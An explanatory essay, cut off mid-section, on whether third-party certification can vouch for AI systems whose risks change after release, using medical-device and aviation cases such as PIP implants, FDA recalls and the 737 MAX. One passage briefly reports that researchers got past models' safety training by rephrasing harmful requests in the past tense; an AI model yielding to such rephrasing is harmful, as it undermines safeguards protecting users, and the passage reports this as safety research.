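# Can Third-Party Certification Verify AI Systems Whose Risks Emerge After Deployment?

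## What a certificate claims, and how an AI system's risk changes after release

Third-party certification is a written attestation, by a body independent of both maker and buyer, that a product, service or organisation meets stated requirements. This body, called the certifier, issues the certificate and can later suspend it. Buyers rely on certificates because few of them could test a kettle or an infusion pump themselves. Apart from wear, a kettle stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but an AI system may not. Its developer (the organisation that builds it) may replace the model inside it, and its deployer (the organisation that puts it to use, such as a hospital or bank) may apply it to people whom nobody considered during testing.

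It is now a practical question how far an outsider can vouch for such a system. In December 2026 the White House said that AI labs would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). In September the Federation of American Scientists had complained in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they choose.

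Specialists disagree about how much of what is needed to certify AI already exists. Kuch and Kirmes, who write from Germany's national accreditation body, find in *AI Certification* that the procedures are "largely in place" but that agreed measures and test methods are missing, such as a threshold above which a model counts as robust. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which proposes machine-readable permits, is much harsher. It argues that static certification fails for software because most AI failures occur after deployment. That most failures occur after deployment is close to true by definition, since a system that nobody uses can harm few people. The real dispute is whether static certification fails, and even this proposal keeps certificates, provided that they expire, cover a narrow use and lapse when the system drifts out of compliance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical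 Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which deals with machines such as robots and vehicles, is milder and objects only to certificates that rest solely on a snapshot from before deployment.

Governments have been cautious about certifying AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) judged the market for checking AI systems too immature for its firms to be accredited or their methods certified, and left the certification of AI products out of scope. In Recital 125 of the AI Act, EU lawmakers cited certifiers' current experience as one reason to let most makers of high-risk AI outside product law assess themselves. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which advocates outside scrutiny, warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly built system of assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

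### Who examines, and what they issue

The international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) provides the usual terms, which classify assessments by who performs them. In a first-party assessment, the maker checks its own product. In a second-party assessment, the checker has a user's interest in the product, as a purchaser does. In a third-party assessment, the checker is independent of the maker and has no such interest.

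Under these definitions, a consultant who acts for the maker and under its control performs a first-party assessment. An AI lab that hires an outside firm therefore gets a third-party assessment only if the firm is free of the lab's control. ISO/IEC also count regulators that protect consumers among the bodies that represent users, so an inspection by such a regulator is a second-party assessment.

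Several neighbouring terms often pass for certification:

- Regulatory approval is a public authority's permission to sell or operate something. A certificate gives no legal guarantee by itself, though a law can attach consequences to it. The EU, for instance, bars makers of certain products from applying the CE mark until a notified body (a certifier that a member state has designated) has assessed them.
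- An audit is an examination against requirements that someone has fixed beforehand. The auditor may finish with a report and issue no certificate at all.
- An evaluation, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the word in *Frontier AI Auditing*, is any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation behind it. It needs no pass mark. An evaluator can report that a model answers 71% of medical questions correctly without anyone having settled whether 71% is enough, whereas a certifier has to have a requirement to hold the result against.
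- Accreditation sits one level up. An accreditation body attests that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial in a stated task.

Kuch and Kirmes hold that only accredited bodies may certify. The ISO/IEC definition of certification does not require accreditation, so a buyer has reason to ask who, if anyone, has checked the certifier.

### An invented certificate, taken apart

Suppose a company sells LungFlag, a program that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and a certifier has examined it. All the details below are made up.

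| Part | Entry in the certificate | What lies outside the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Item covered | LungFlag 4.2, with a digital fingerprint of its model file | Version 4.3; the hospital's own imaging software |
| Requirements | Flags at least 90% of collapsed lungs; wrongly flags at most 8% of other images | Other diseases; accuracy within each group of patients |
| Evidence | A test on 6,000 images from five hospitals; a two-day audit of the developer | Images from a sixth hospital; what doctors do with a flag |
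| Date | Issued 2 March 2026, expires 1 March 2029 | Whatever anyone learns after the issue date |
| Conditions | Adult patients; three named scanner models; a radiologist reads every image | Whether the hospital keeps to them |

Real certificates have a similar structure. Under *Annex VII* of the EU's AI Act, a notified body's certificate must name the provider, identify the system, give the conclusions of the examination and list any conditions for its validity.

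Strictly, the LungFlag certificate shows only that the certifier had evidence on 2 March that one version met two thresholds on one set of images. The hospital wants to know how the system will perform on next week's patients, which is a different kind of claim. ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which confirms that a claim about existing events or results is true, from validation, which confirms only that a claim about an intended future use is plausible.

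A validity condition is a stated fact that must stay true for a certificate's past finding to apply to future use. Brundage and colleagues give as examples the model version, the safety configuration and the deployment pathway (the route by which a model reaches its users). They want an auditor's conclusions to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails, because a conclusion that was accurate when made can mislead within days or weeks.

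A certificate can also cover an organisation's management system rather than a product. It then attests that the organisation has, and follows, procedures for building and supervising its AI. For complex models whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, Kuch and Kirmes call such certificates the only "trust anchor" available. But a hospital would be wrong to read one as a finding about LungFlag's accuracy.

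### Three sources of change after release

In older fields such as rail or nuclear power, the argument that a system is safe is largely settled once engineers have checked the design against fixed requirements, and it stays settled until the design changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this approach fits AI badly because developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it, and because the risk changes with later training, added software and where the system is used.

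First, the system itself changes. A shop's chatbot that passed its tests when it only answered questions is later allowed to issue refunds. Sometimes the deployer has no say, because many applications run on another company's model, which that company may update without notice, as Lee and colleagues point out. Small changes can also add up. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) raises this problem for systems that AI companies run in-house, where a company can call each change immaterial and never trigger a reassessment. If LungFlag detects 92% of collapsed lungs at first and each of ten updates lowers that rate by half a percentage point, it ends at 87%, below the certified 90%, though no single update looked serious.

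Second, the data change. A bank might train a fraud detector on purchases made with stolen cards, only for criminals to switch to talking customers into making transfers themselves. This is usually called drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, that can alter its performance. A hospital that begins to admit much older patients has the first kind, because its images look different. The bank has the second kind if transfers that look ordinary and used to be harmless are now often fraudulent. In both cases the software is still identical to the certified version and has the same fingerprint.

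Third, the use changes. Radiologists who have seen LungFlag get it right for months stop looking closely at the images it leaves unflagged. Of 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung, LungFlag flags 900, and careful radiologists find 80 of the 100 it misses, so 20 go undiagnosed. Once the radiologists stop checking, all 100 go undiagnosed. The harm has grown fivefold with the same software and the same kind of patient, and repeating the certifier's test would give the same result as before. New users and deliberate misuse are also changes in use. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), notes that such uses are hard to predict across different settings.

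One decision can cause more than one of these changes. If the hospital starts using LungFlag on children, both the data and the use have changed, and the system no longer meets a condition of its certificate.

Some risks that appear after release are new, like the bank's fraudsters. Others existed all along but were discovered later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes how researchers got past models' safety training by rephrasing harmful requests, for example in the past tense. This worked without any change to the models. The report also cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models that scored well on standard tests still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

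Whether a risk is new or was present at release helps explain what went wrong with a certificate. The certifier's finding may have been correct when it was made and become outdated as a new risk emerged. If the risk was already there, the evidence was too thin from the start, and a rule about updates would not have helped because there was no update. A rough test is whether the failure would have happened on release day, with that day's data and users. Misuse is harder to classify because a weakness can be years old while the risk rises sharply only when somebody posts instructions for exploiting it.

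New risks can also be hard to detect. In another study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers gave language models further training to make them sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. A certifier who reran only the standard tests after this change to the system could have missed the added risk.

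### Six tasks, and who can do them

Keeping a certificate meaningful through these changes requires six tasks. The table assigns them according to who can act, regardless of what a particular law requires.

| Task | Developer | Certifier | Deployer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix what is certified | Describes version and intended use | Writes both into the certificate | Checks that its own copy and use match | Sets minimum contents |
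| Test it | Tests before release | Repeats tests or runs its own | Tests on local data | Sets requirements; may test |
| Control changes | Announces changes | Decides whether to reassess | Controls local settings and uses | Defines which changes count |
| Monitor use | Collects evidence from customers | Repeats audits and sample tests | Compares outputs with what happened | Inspects products on the market |
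| Report failures | Notifies authority and certifier | Reviews the certificate | Notifies developer or authority | Investigates; warns others |
| Withdraw what fails | Recalls it or restores an earlier version | Suspends or revokes the certificate | Stops using it | Orders it off the market |

All the other tasks depend on the first, because without a record of what the certifier examined, nobody can tell whether it has changed. Change control, the rules that decide which changes need a new assessment, then covers deliberate changes to the system or its approved use. It would miss the radiologists' growing trust in LungFlag, which nobody decided on. To detect that, someone has to compare the program's output with later diagnoses.

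Post-market monitoring is the maker's collection of evidence on how its product performs in use, and surveillance is the certifier's own checking after it issues a certificate. Neither requires running every test all the time. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, distinguishes between review on calendar dates, continuous monitoring, scheduled challenges to a system, and reassessment after a particular event. It presents the benefit of dividing monitoring this way as a hypothesis.

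The knowledge these tasks need is spread across different parties. The hospital learns which patients turned out to be ill, and the developer knows what went into the last update. The certifier knows neither unless someone tells it or it has a right to look. Certification rules therefore rely heavily on the developer's notice of a coming change and on the incident report, which tells an authority or certifier that a product in use has caused or nearly caused harm. Under the EU's *Annex VII*, the provider must announce any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change requires a new assessment.

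Withdrawal covers any act that takes a product or its certificate out of use, and these acts require different powers. A developer that runs the system on its own servers can restore an earlier version for every customer at once, while a certifier can withdraw only its own certificate. Forcing a product off the market takes legal authority, such as the power to order a withdrawal or recall that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mentions for the Commission's AI Office. If LungFlag lost its certificate, the hospital could keep using it unless a law or contract made the certificate a condition of use.

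## How medical device certification deals with failures after sale

EU law requires a certificate for the sale of all but the simplest medical devices. A company that loses its certificate cannot put new units on the market, so a certifier's decision matters more here than it would for an ordinary chatbot. Device law also assigns nearly all of the six tasks to someone, and lawmakers had a notorious failure to learn from when they wrote it.

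### A device's path through the EU system

Suppose LungFlag's developer wants to sell the program in Europe. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sorts devices into four classes by risk. LungFlag would probably fall into class IIb, the second highest, because a missed collapsed lung can do serious harm. The developer chooses a notified body and pays it. The notified body audits the developer's management system, including its procedures for purchasing and complaints. For most class IIb devices, it also needs to read only one representative technical file for each group of similar products. In class III, the highest, it reads the file of every device. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts at most five years. The developer then declares that its product conforms to the regulation and applies the CE mark itself.

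The notified body audits the developer at least once a year. At least once every five years, it must arrive unannounced and test a sample of the developer's products. The developer must collect evidence from customers and, for class IIb devices, write a yearly safety report that the notified body can read. If a device has caused or might have caused death or serious harm, the developer must tell the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious threat to public health. The developer must then investigate the fault, correct it, and explain the correction to users in a field safety notice. The correction can be a recall, a software patch or a new warning. The national authority judges whether the response is enough and can order the product off the market.

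The five-year limit may soon disappear. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the regulation to reduce the burden on manufacturers (European Parliament, 2025). According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, one of the changes would remove the fixed five-year recertification cycle. In a June 2026 progress report, the Council of the EU (2026) described the plan as combining cheaper certification with stronger oversight of notified bodies.

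Parliament's public health committee had adopted its position by early December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. In TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, the association of German testing companies warns that the member states' position would open safety gaps by reducing independent checks. Its members earn their living from such checks, which is a reason to read the warning with care but not to dismiss it. None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU expected the full Parliament to vote in early 2027, after which the two institutions must agree on a common text.

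### The PIP breast implants

Almost everything a notified body reads comes from the company it is checking. The best-known European case of a manufacturer exploiting this is Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company.

*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, sets out the chronology. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and later renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into class III, TÜV Rheinland also examined the design file, which listed Nusil gel as the filling, and certified the design in March 2004. PIP had been using a different, unapproved gel since October 2002. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. Because the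 implants could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation, the health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution.

TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP's factory between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. According to the facts German courts supplied to the EU's highest court, it never inspected PIP's business records or had an implant examined. TÜV Rheinland argues in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that the rules required it to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished products. PIP showed TÜV Rheinland's auditors extensive paperwork about a gel it often did not use. French criminal courts convicted PIP's managers and treated TÜV Rheinland as a victim of the fraud.

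The fraud was detectable, however. PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew that auditors were coming. They deleted purchases of that gel from the purchasing database but left the entries for Nusil gel unchanged. Those entries showed that PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, a year in which it made about 20,000 of the implants in question. Comparing the two figures would have shown that the implants contained something else.

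TÜV Rheinland replied that this comparison was difficult. PIP bought many materials for several kinds of implant, and an auditor would have had to allow for old stock and cancelled orders, which made sense only if there was already a reason for suspicion. TÜV Rheinland also argued that incident data had given it no such reason. Citing a report by the French health authorities, it put the cumulative rupture rate at about 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, in line with other makers' implants, with a rise only at the end of 2009. In any case, the rules did not require incident reports to be sent to certifiers. The Cour de cassation did not have to settle these points because it found the missing purchases sufficient. But if the rupture figures are right, incident reports gave little warning for most of the seven years in which PIP sold a product that differed from the certified one.

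Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient in Germany who had received PIP implants in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for 40,000 euros, and her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. Its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), in case C-219/15, held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. They did have to stay alert, and if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps needed to decide whether the certificate could stand. The judges reasoned that a certifier could not do its job if it were free to ignore such evidence. They also held that notified bodies act to protect patients, but left it to national law whether patients can claim damages.

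This gives certifiers an incentive to check little, because they will then find little evidence that obliges them to do more. The French courts weakened this incentive. TÜV Rheinland's own auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps of an audit, and they had checked PIP's purchasing department from November 2004 onwards. The Cour de cassation therefore considered the absence of any gel purchases an obvious anomaly that called for an unannounced visit, and found that such a visit would have exposed the fraud. The German and French courts had thus relied on different accounts of what the same auditors did. Germany's federal court later rejected a claim based on the contract between PIP and TÜV Rheinland. Winau, Kaiser and colleagues explain in *External conformity assessment procedures for high-risk AI-systems* that PIP had hired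 a certifier to get access to the market and had no contractual interest of its own in protecting patients.

Compensation in France has been slow. In February 2021, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others whose documents did not show that they had the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). Three months later, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) held two TÜV companies liable for a limited period and granted women provisional sums of 3,000 or 6,000 euros. In 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault in the Aix case but annulled the damages. The Aix judges had held TÜV Rheinland liable for implants sold since April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the first audit that should have caught it took place in November 2004. The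 case then went to the appeal court in Lyon. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) report in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* that two rulings in 2024 again linked a certifier's liability to inspections it should have carried out.

The old directive allowed notified bodies to make unannounced visits, and the 2017 regulation made those visits compulsory. For class III devices, the regulation also requires certifiers to check, where appropriate, that the quantities of purchased materials match the number of finished devices, a check that would have caught PIP. Software has no raw materials to count, so the nearest equivalent might be to compare the cryptographic hash of the certified model file with the hash of the file running at a customer's site, because the developer controls only one of the two files.

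### The American route

In the United States, a public authority, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides which devices may go on sale. Most reach the market through a route called 510(k), which requires the maker to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. LungFlag's developer would look for an earlier program that flags urgent X-rays and argue that LungFlag does the same job about as safely.

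Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that 877 of 903 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's public list took the 510(k) route, which compares a new device with an earlier one. Another 22 went through the De Novo procedure, for devices with no predecessor, and only two went through premarket approval, the strictest route. Under 510(k), a new device can still be compared with one that its maker has voluntarily recalled.

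Similarity to an earlier device is weak evidence if nobody tested the earlier device well. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial and three to a study of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. Their search would have missed trials that makers never registered or published. They add that the FDA also monitors devices in ways the public cannot see, so a lack of published evidence does not prove a lack of oversight.

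For some 510(k) devices, the maker can have an accredited outside organisation review the application in place of FDA staff. High-risk devices and De Novo applications are excluded. The outside reviewer makes a recommendation and the FDA decides, so in ISO/IEC's terms this is third-party assessment but not third-party certification. The reviewer's job ends with the recommendation, and no independent certifier returns every year as a notified body does. A clearance does not expire, although the FDA can inspect factories and approve some future updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

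After sale, the American system depends largely on reports and recalls. Manufacturers must report serious problems to a public FDA database called MAUDE, and doctors and nurses may do so voluntarily. A recall is a company's removal or correction of a product that breaks the FDA's rules (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025, *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*). A recalled program may therefore stay in use once its maker has patched it. Companies nearly always start recalls themselves.

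### What recalls of AI devices reveal

Two studies have counted these recalls. Both start from the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, so their samples largely overlap and their totals can't be added together.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%. Some devices were recalled several times, for a total of 182 recalls, and 79 of those (43%) came within a year of clearance. That is roughly double the rate earlier research had found for 510(k) devices in general.

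Recalls do tend to come early, but the 43% figure overstates the pattern. It is a share of recall events, so one device can count many times. The devices are also new, and one that the FDA cleared in 2023 had not yet had time for a late recall. The study's survival analysis is a better guide because it accounts for differences in follow-up time. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall in their first year, another 3.1% over the next two years combined, and 1.7% over the two years after that.

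Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This association does not show that missing validation caused the recalls, and the study counted only validation mentioned in public summaries. It also left out software updates that makers had not labelled as recalls. This is a serious gap for AI, because the count misses faulty models that developers fix through such updates.

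*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues. It adds problem reports from MAUDE and field safety notices from 18 European countries, and models the time from authorisation to recall. Makers had recalled 43 devices (4.8%), half of them within 458 days of authorisation. Many of these recalls may have had little to do with AI, since 29 of the 43 devices combined software with hardware. Makers had recalled 12.1% of such products, compared with 2.1% of standalone programs like LungFlag.

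Usage problems, where people did not use the device as its maker expected, were the most common kind among the recalled devices. They appeared in the records of 12 devices, compared with 11 for software faults and ten for faulty output, and one device could have several kinds. A difference of one device is weak evidence for a ranking. Ren and colleagues write that use-related problems "most often triggered recalls", which goes further than their data. The records show that someone reported such a problem with a device that its maker recalled, but the maker may have recalled it for another reason.

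Chen and colleagues looked at 162 recalls of AI devices and the causes listed in FDA records, which are based mainly on the makers' own analyses. Software design accounted for 68 recalls and use error for only two, while 37 were still under investigation. The two findings are compatible if poor design leads people to misuse a product. A certifier would still want to know whether a problem began with the design or the use, because it can examine a product's design before release but sees little of how hospitals use the product.

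Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could issue clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. The Commission, by contrast, plans to drop fixed recertification. The recall data do not strongly support either approach. Most of the recalled devices failed long before a five-year renewal would have been due, so a short first certificate would be more likely to catch such failures than a long one. However, recalls are poor evidence about slower failures, for which a later renewal might matter more.

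The data also don't show whether third-party review works. In Ren and colleagues' sample, makers had recalled 24 of the 437 devices eligible for third-party review (5.5%) and 19 of the 466 ineligible devices (4.1%). Chance could easily produce a gap this small. After the researchers adjusted for other features of the devices, the gap reversed, and ineligible devices had an estimated 1.67 times the hazard of recall. The 95% credible interval was 0.86 to 5.05, so ineligible devices could be somewhat less prone to recall than eligible ones or far more prone. Ren and colleagues suggest that the estimate may be higher for ineligible devices because they carry more inherent risk.

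Even a precise estimate would not have measured the effect of outside review, because eligibility means only that a maker was allowed to use an outside reviewer. Many eligible devices may have gone to FDA staff instead. A fair test would compare devices that outsiders reviewed with similar ones that the FDA reviewed.

### Why incident reports miss a slow loss of accuracy

A report to MAUDE or to a European authority starts when someone notices a problem and suspects the device. That works for a cracked casing or a program that crashes. A decline in accuracy is much harder to notice because it shows only across many patients, and the person reporting is usually looking at one patient's case.

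LungFlag's certificate allows it to miss one collapsed lung in ten, or 100 a year at a hospital that sees 1,000 patients with the condition. If its detection rate fell to 87%, it would miss 130. The extra 30 would look just like the other 100, so a doctor who found one would have no reason to think the program had changed. If doctors reported one miss in every hundred, the hospital would send about one report a year before the decline and 1.3 after it, a difference nobody could tell from chance.

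The databases also don't record how many patients each device assessed, so ten problem reports could mean a faulty device or a widely used one. Many AI programs' errors can be detected only if somebody later learns the right answer. If a program misses a patient's illness and another hospital finds it, the first hospital's records may never show the error.

Ren and colleagues' figures suggest that many failures go unrecorded. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE and no matching European safety notice. The researchers searched by the names of makers and devices, so they may have missed some matches. Still, anyone watching only those two sources would have had no warning for about half of the devices that makers later recalled. The study also doesn't cover devices that slowly lost accuracy but were never recalled.

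Windecker and colleagues attribute such drift to changes in a hospital's patients, scanners or scanner settings, which a nurse would not think to report as incidents. They conclude that AI devices need continued monitoring after approval, even at the centre that supplied their training data.

EU law covers this problem in principle. It counts a deterioration in a device's performance as an incident, and manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in non-serious incidents if the increase could change the balance of benefit and risk. But a manufacturer can only find a trend in the cases it hears about, and LungFlag's developer would hear about hardly any of the 30 extra misses.

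## How aviation deals with parts that fail in service

Aviation has stronger arrangements than medicine for finding and correcting faults after sale. Airlines must by law report certain faults, airliners carry flight recorders, and a regulator can ground every aircraft of a type until its operator has repaired it. Private certifiers have a smaller role than they do with medical devices. Many aviation permissions are called certificates, but a public authority issues most of them, so they are regulatory approvals.

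### How a part becomes legal to fit

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of a whole airliner, including parts such as its fuel pumps, and issues a type certificate for it. A separate production certificate allows a factory to build copies of that design if the FAA has accepted the factory's quality system. An airline may fit a fuel pump that comes from such a factory.

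A rival company can sell its own version of the pump if it obtains a Parts Manufacturer Approval, which covers both the design and the production of a replacement part. The company either shows that its design is identical to the approved one, often because it has a licence, or submits tests and calculations to show that its pump meets the same safety rules. A few kinds of part, such as bolts made to a published specification, need no approval of their own. Anyone who wants to alter the aircraft's design rather than just replace a part needs a further approval.

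A part normally comes with an authorised release certificate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft designs in Europe, calls this document EASA Form 1, and the American equivalent is FAA Form 8130-3. The certificate identifies the part and attests that it matches the approved design and is safe to use. A workshop that repairs the part issues a new certificate. For parts with a fixed life, such as turbine discs, the airline also needs a record of use since the part left the factory. A disc with a gap in that record is worth little more than scrap, even if it looks sound.

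| Who checks | What they check | Who pays them |
|---|---|---|
| FAA or EASA staff | New designs; factories' quality systems | The regulator |
| Delegates inside companies | Many design details; finished parts | The maker, though they act for the regulator |
| Accredited quality auditors | A supplier's management system | The supplier |
| Receiving inspectors | A delivered part's papers and visible condition | The airline or workshop |

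The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every drawing of a new airliner. US law therefore lets it authorise a company's own employees to approve much of the work on its behalf, and the largest manufacturers have departments of these delegates. The delegates act with the state's authority, but in ISO/IEC's terms their position is close to that of a first-party assessor, because the manufacturer employs them.

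The accredited quality auditors are the true third parties. They certify suppliers under AS9100, the aerospace version of a general quality-management standard. Airbus, Boeing and other large buyers expect suppliers to hold this certificate, but the FAA does not require it. The certificate covers the supplier's procedures, not the pumps it makes.

Parts brokers, who buy and resell parts without making or repairing them, need no licence from the FAA or EASA. American brokers can join a voluntary scheme in which private auditors check how they keep records. An airline that buys from a broker therefore depends mostly on the part's paperwork.

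### The forged certificates of AOG Technics

The British broker AOG Technics sold more than 60,000 engine parts with forged release certificates between January 2019 and July 2023, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*. Its director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, altered genuine certificates on his home computer. He also made up shipping records to suggest that AOG had bought directly from manufacturers such as the French company Safran, and invented quality managers to sign the paperwork. Most of the parts were for the CFM56, the world's most widely used airliner engine.

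The parts sold for £6.9 million, or about £115 each. That low average price helps explain why the fraud lasted, since few buyers would pay a laboratory to examine a £115 part. Aviation Week's *AOG Technics Fraudster Gets Prison Sentence* reports that the certificates described parts as new or overhauled when they were neither, and an inspector can't always see the difference.

The fraud ended when an airline asked Safran whether the certificate for one part was genuine. Airline Routes & Ground Services credits an engineer at the Portuguese airline TAP with the discovery. Safran recognised the certificate as a fake, and the British, American and European regulators issued alerts about everything AOG had sold. Airlines grounded aircraft, and they and the manufacturers lost an estimated £39.3 million, nearly six times what the parts had sold for. Zamora Yrala pleaded guilty in December 2025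 and was sentenced in February 2026 to four years and eight months.

The airline's check succeeded because it asked the company that had supposedly issued the certificate whether it was genuine. Other buyers had accepted a certificate because it looked right, though any buyer could easily have made the same check in 2019. Software buyers could do so routinely if certifiers published the fingerprints of certified versions.

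Records also helped airlines find the parts they had bought from AOG, because they could search for its name. Parts that AOG had sold to other suppliers were presumably harder to find.

### From a defect to a compulsory repair

Now suppose the certificate is genuine, but the pump has a design fault and catches fire in flight. The airline must send the FAA a service difficulty report within 96 hours, as it must for other listed problems such as engine shutdowns and faults in the flight controls. The pump's maker must separately report a serious failure within 24 hours of establishing that it happened. European rules allow 72 hours, which is still far less than the usual limit for medical devices.

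FAA engineers then estimate how many accidents the fault would cause if nobody corrected it. In simplified form, they multiply the fleet's remaining flight hours by the chance of the fault in each hour and by the chance that the fault leads to a crash. If 1,000 aircraft each have 50,000 hours left to fly, and the pump catches fire once in 10 million hours, the expected number of fires is five. If one fire in ten brings down an aircraft, the expected number of crashes is 0.5. The chance that a fault leads to a crash is often the least certain factor, because it depends on how pilots react to an emergency that few of them have faced.

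If the FAA finds that the pump is unsafe and that other aircraft of the same design probably have the same problem, it can issue an airworthiness directive. This is a legal rule that names the affected aircraft, the required work and the deadline. The FAA normally publishes a draft for comment, but in an emergency it can send the directive straight to the owners. Anyone who flies an affected aircraft past the deadline without the repair breaks the law. The directive binds every operator, even if the maker objects or has gone out of business.

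### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the plane's nose down when the nose appeared to be too high. Boeing had let MCAS act on a single sensor's reading and had left it out of the pilots' manual.

Boeing's delegates had handled much of the certification on the FAA's behalf. Boeing originally limited MCAS to moving the horizontal surface at the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, but raised the limit to 2.5 degrees during flight testing. In October 2019, an international panel convened by the FAA concluded that the certification documents had not kept up with such changes. Separate groups had each received only part of the information about MCAS, and the FAA's staff knew too little about the system to judge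 it. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

The delegates also had reason to be careful about what they said. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, which a committee of the US House of Representatives later made public, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure. An outside certifier would have been less exposed to pressure from Boeing's managers, though it would still have depended on Boeing for its fee. But independence alone would not have been enough, because an outsider reading the same documents would have found a description of a weaker MCAS than the one on the aircraft.

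The FAA failed again after the crash. Nine days later, it issued an emergency directive telling airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how to stop the nose from being forced down, but the directive did not name MCAS. In early December 2018, FAA engineers estimated that without a fix, the fault would cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, even if 99 out of 100 crews responded correctly within ten seconds. The House committee published this estimate a year later. The FAA judged that the new instructions reduced the risk enough for the MAX to keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

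On 10 March 2019 another MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on 13 March. The FAA kept it grounded until November 2020, when a new directive required software that compares two sensors.

Even the figure of 15 was probably too low. It applied to an expected fleet of about 4,800 aircraft, but fewer than 400 were flying when the second one crashed. By the FAA's estimate, those aircraft would have had little more than one crash over their whole working lives. Assuming a working life of 25 to 30 years and a constant risk, the chance of a second crash within five months was below 2%. The FAA may have been unlucky, but its engineers more likely expected too much of the pilots. In any case, an estimate of 15 crashes should have alarmed the FAA. Its officials had the report and the power to ground the aircraft, but they chose to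 change the manual instead.

### The A320 software action of November 2025

Seven years later, regulators handled another flight-control fault much faster. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The plane lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to the investigators' account on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US accident records. The event lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, from the French accident investigation agency BEA.

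AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* quotes JetBlue's service difficulty report, which traced the fault to one of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers (ELACs). These computers control pitch and roll. Mechanics had replaced the faulty one, the new one had passed its tests, and JetBlue considered the system fit for service. Someone who read only this report would have concluded that one computer had failed and that JetBlue had dealt with it.

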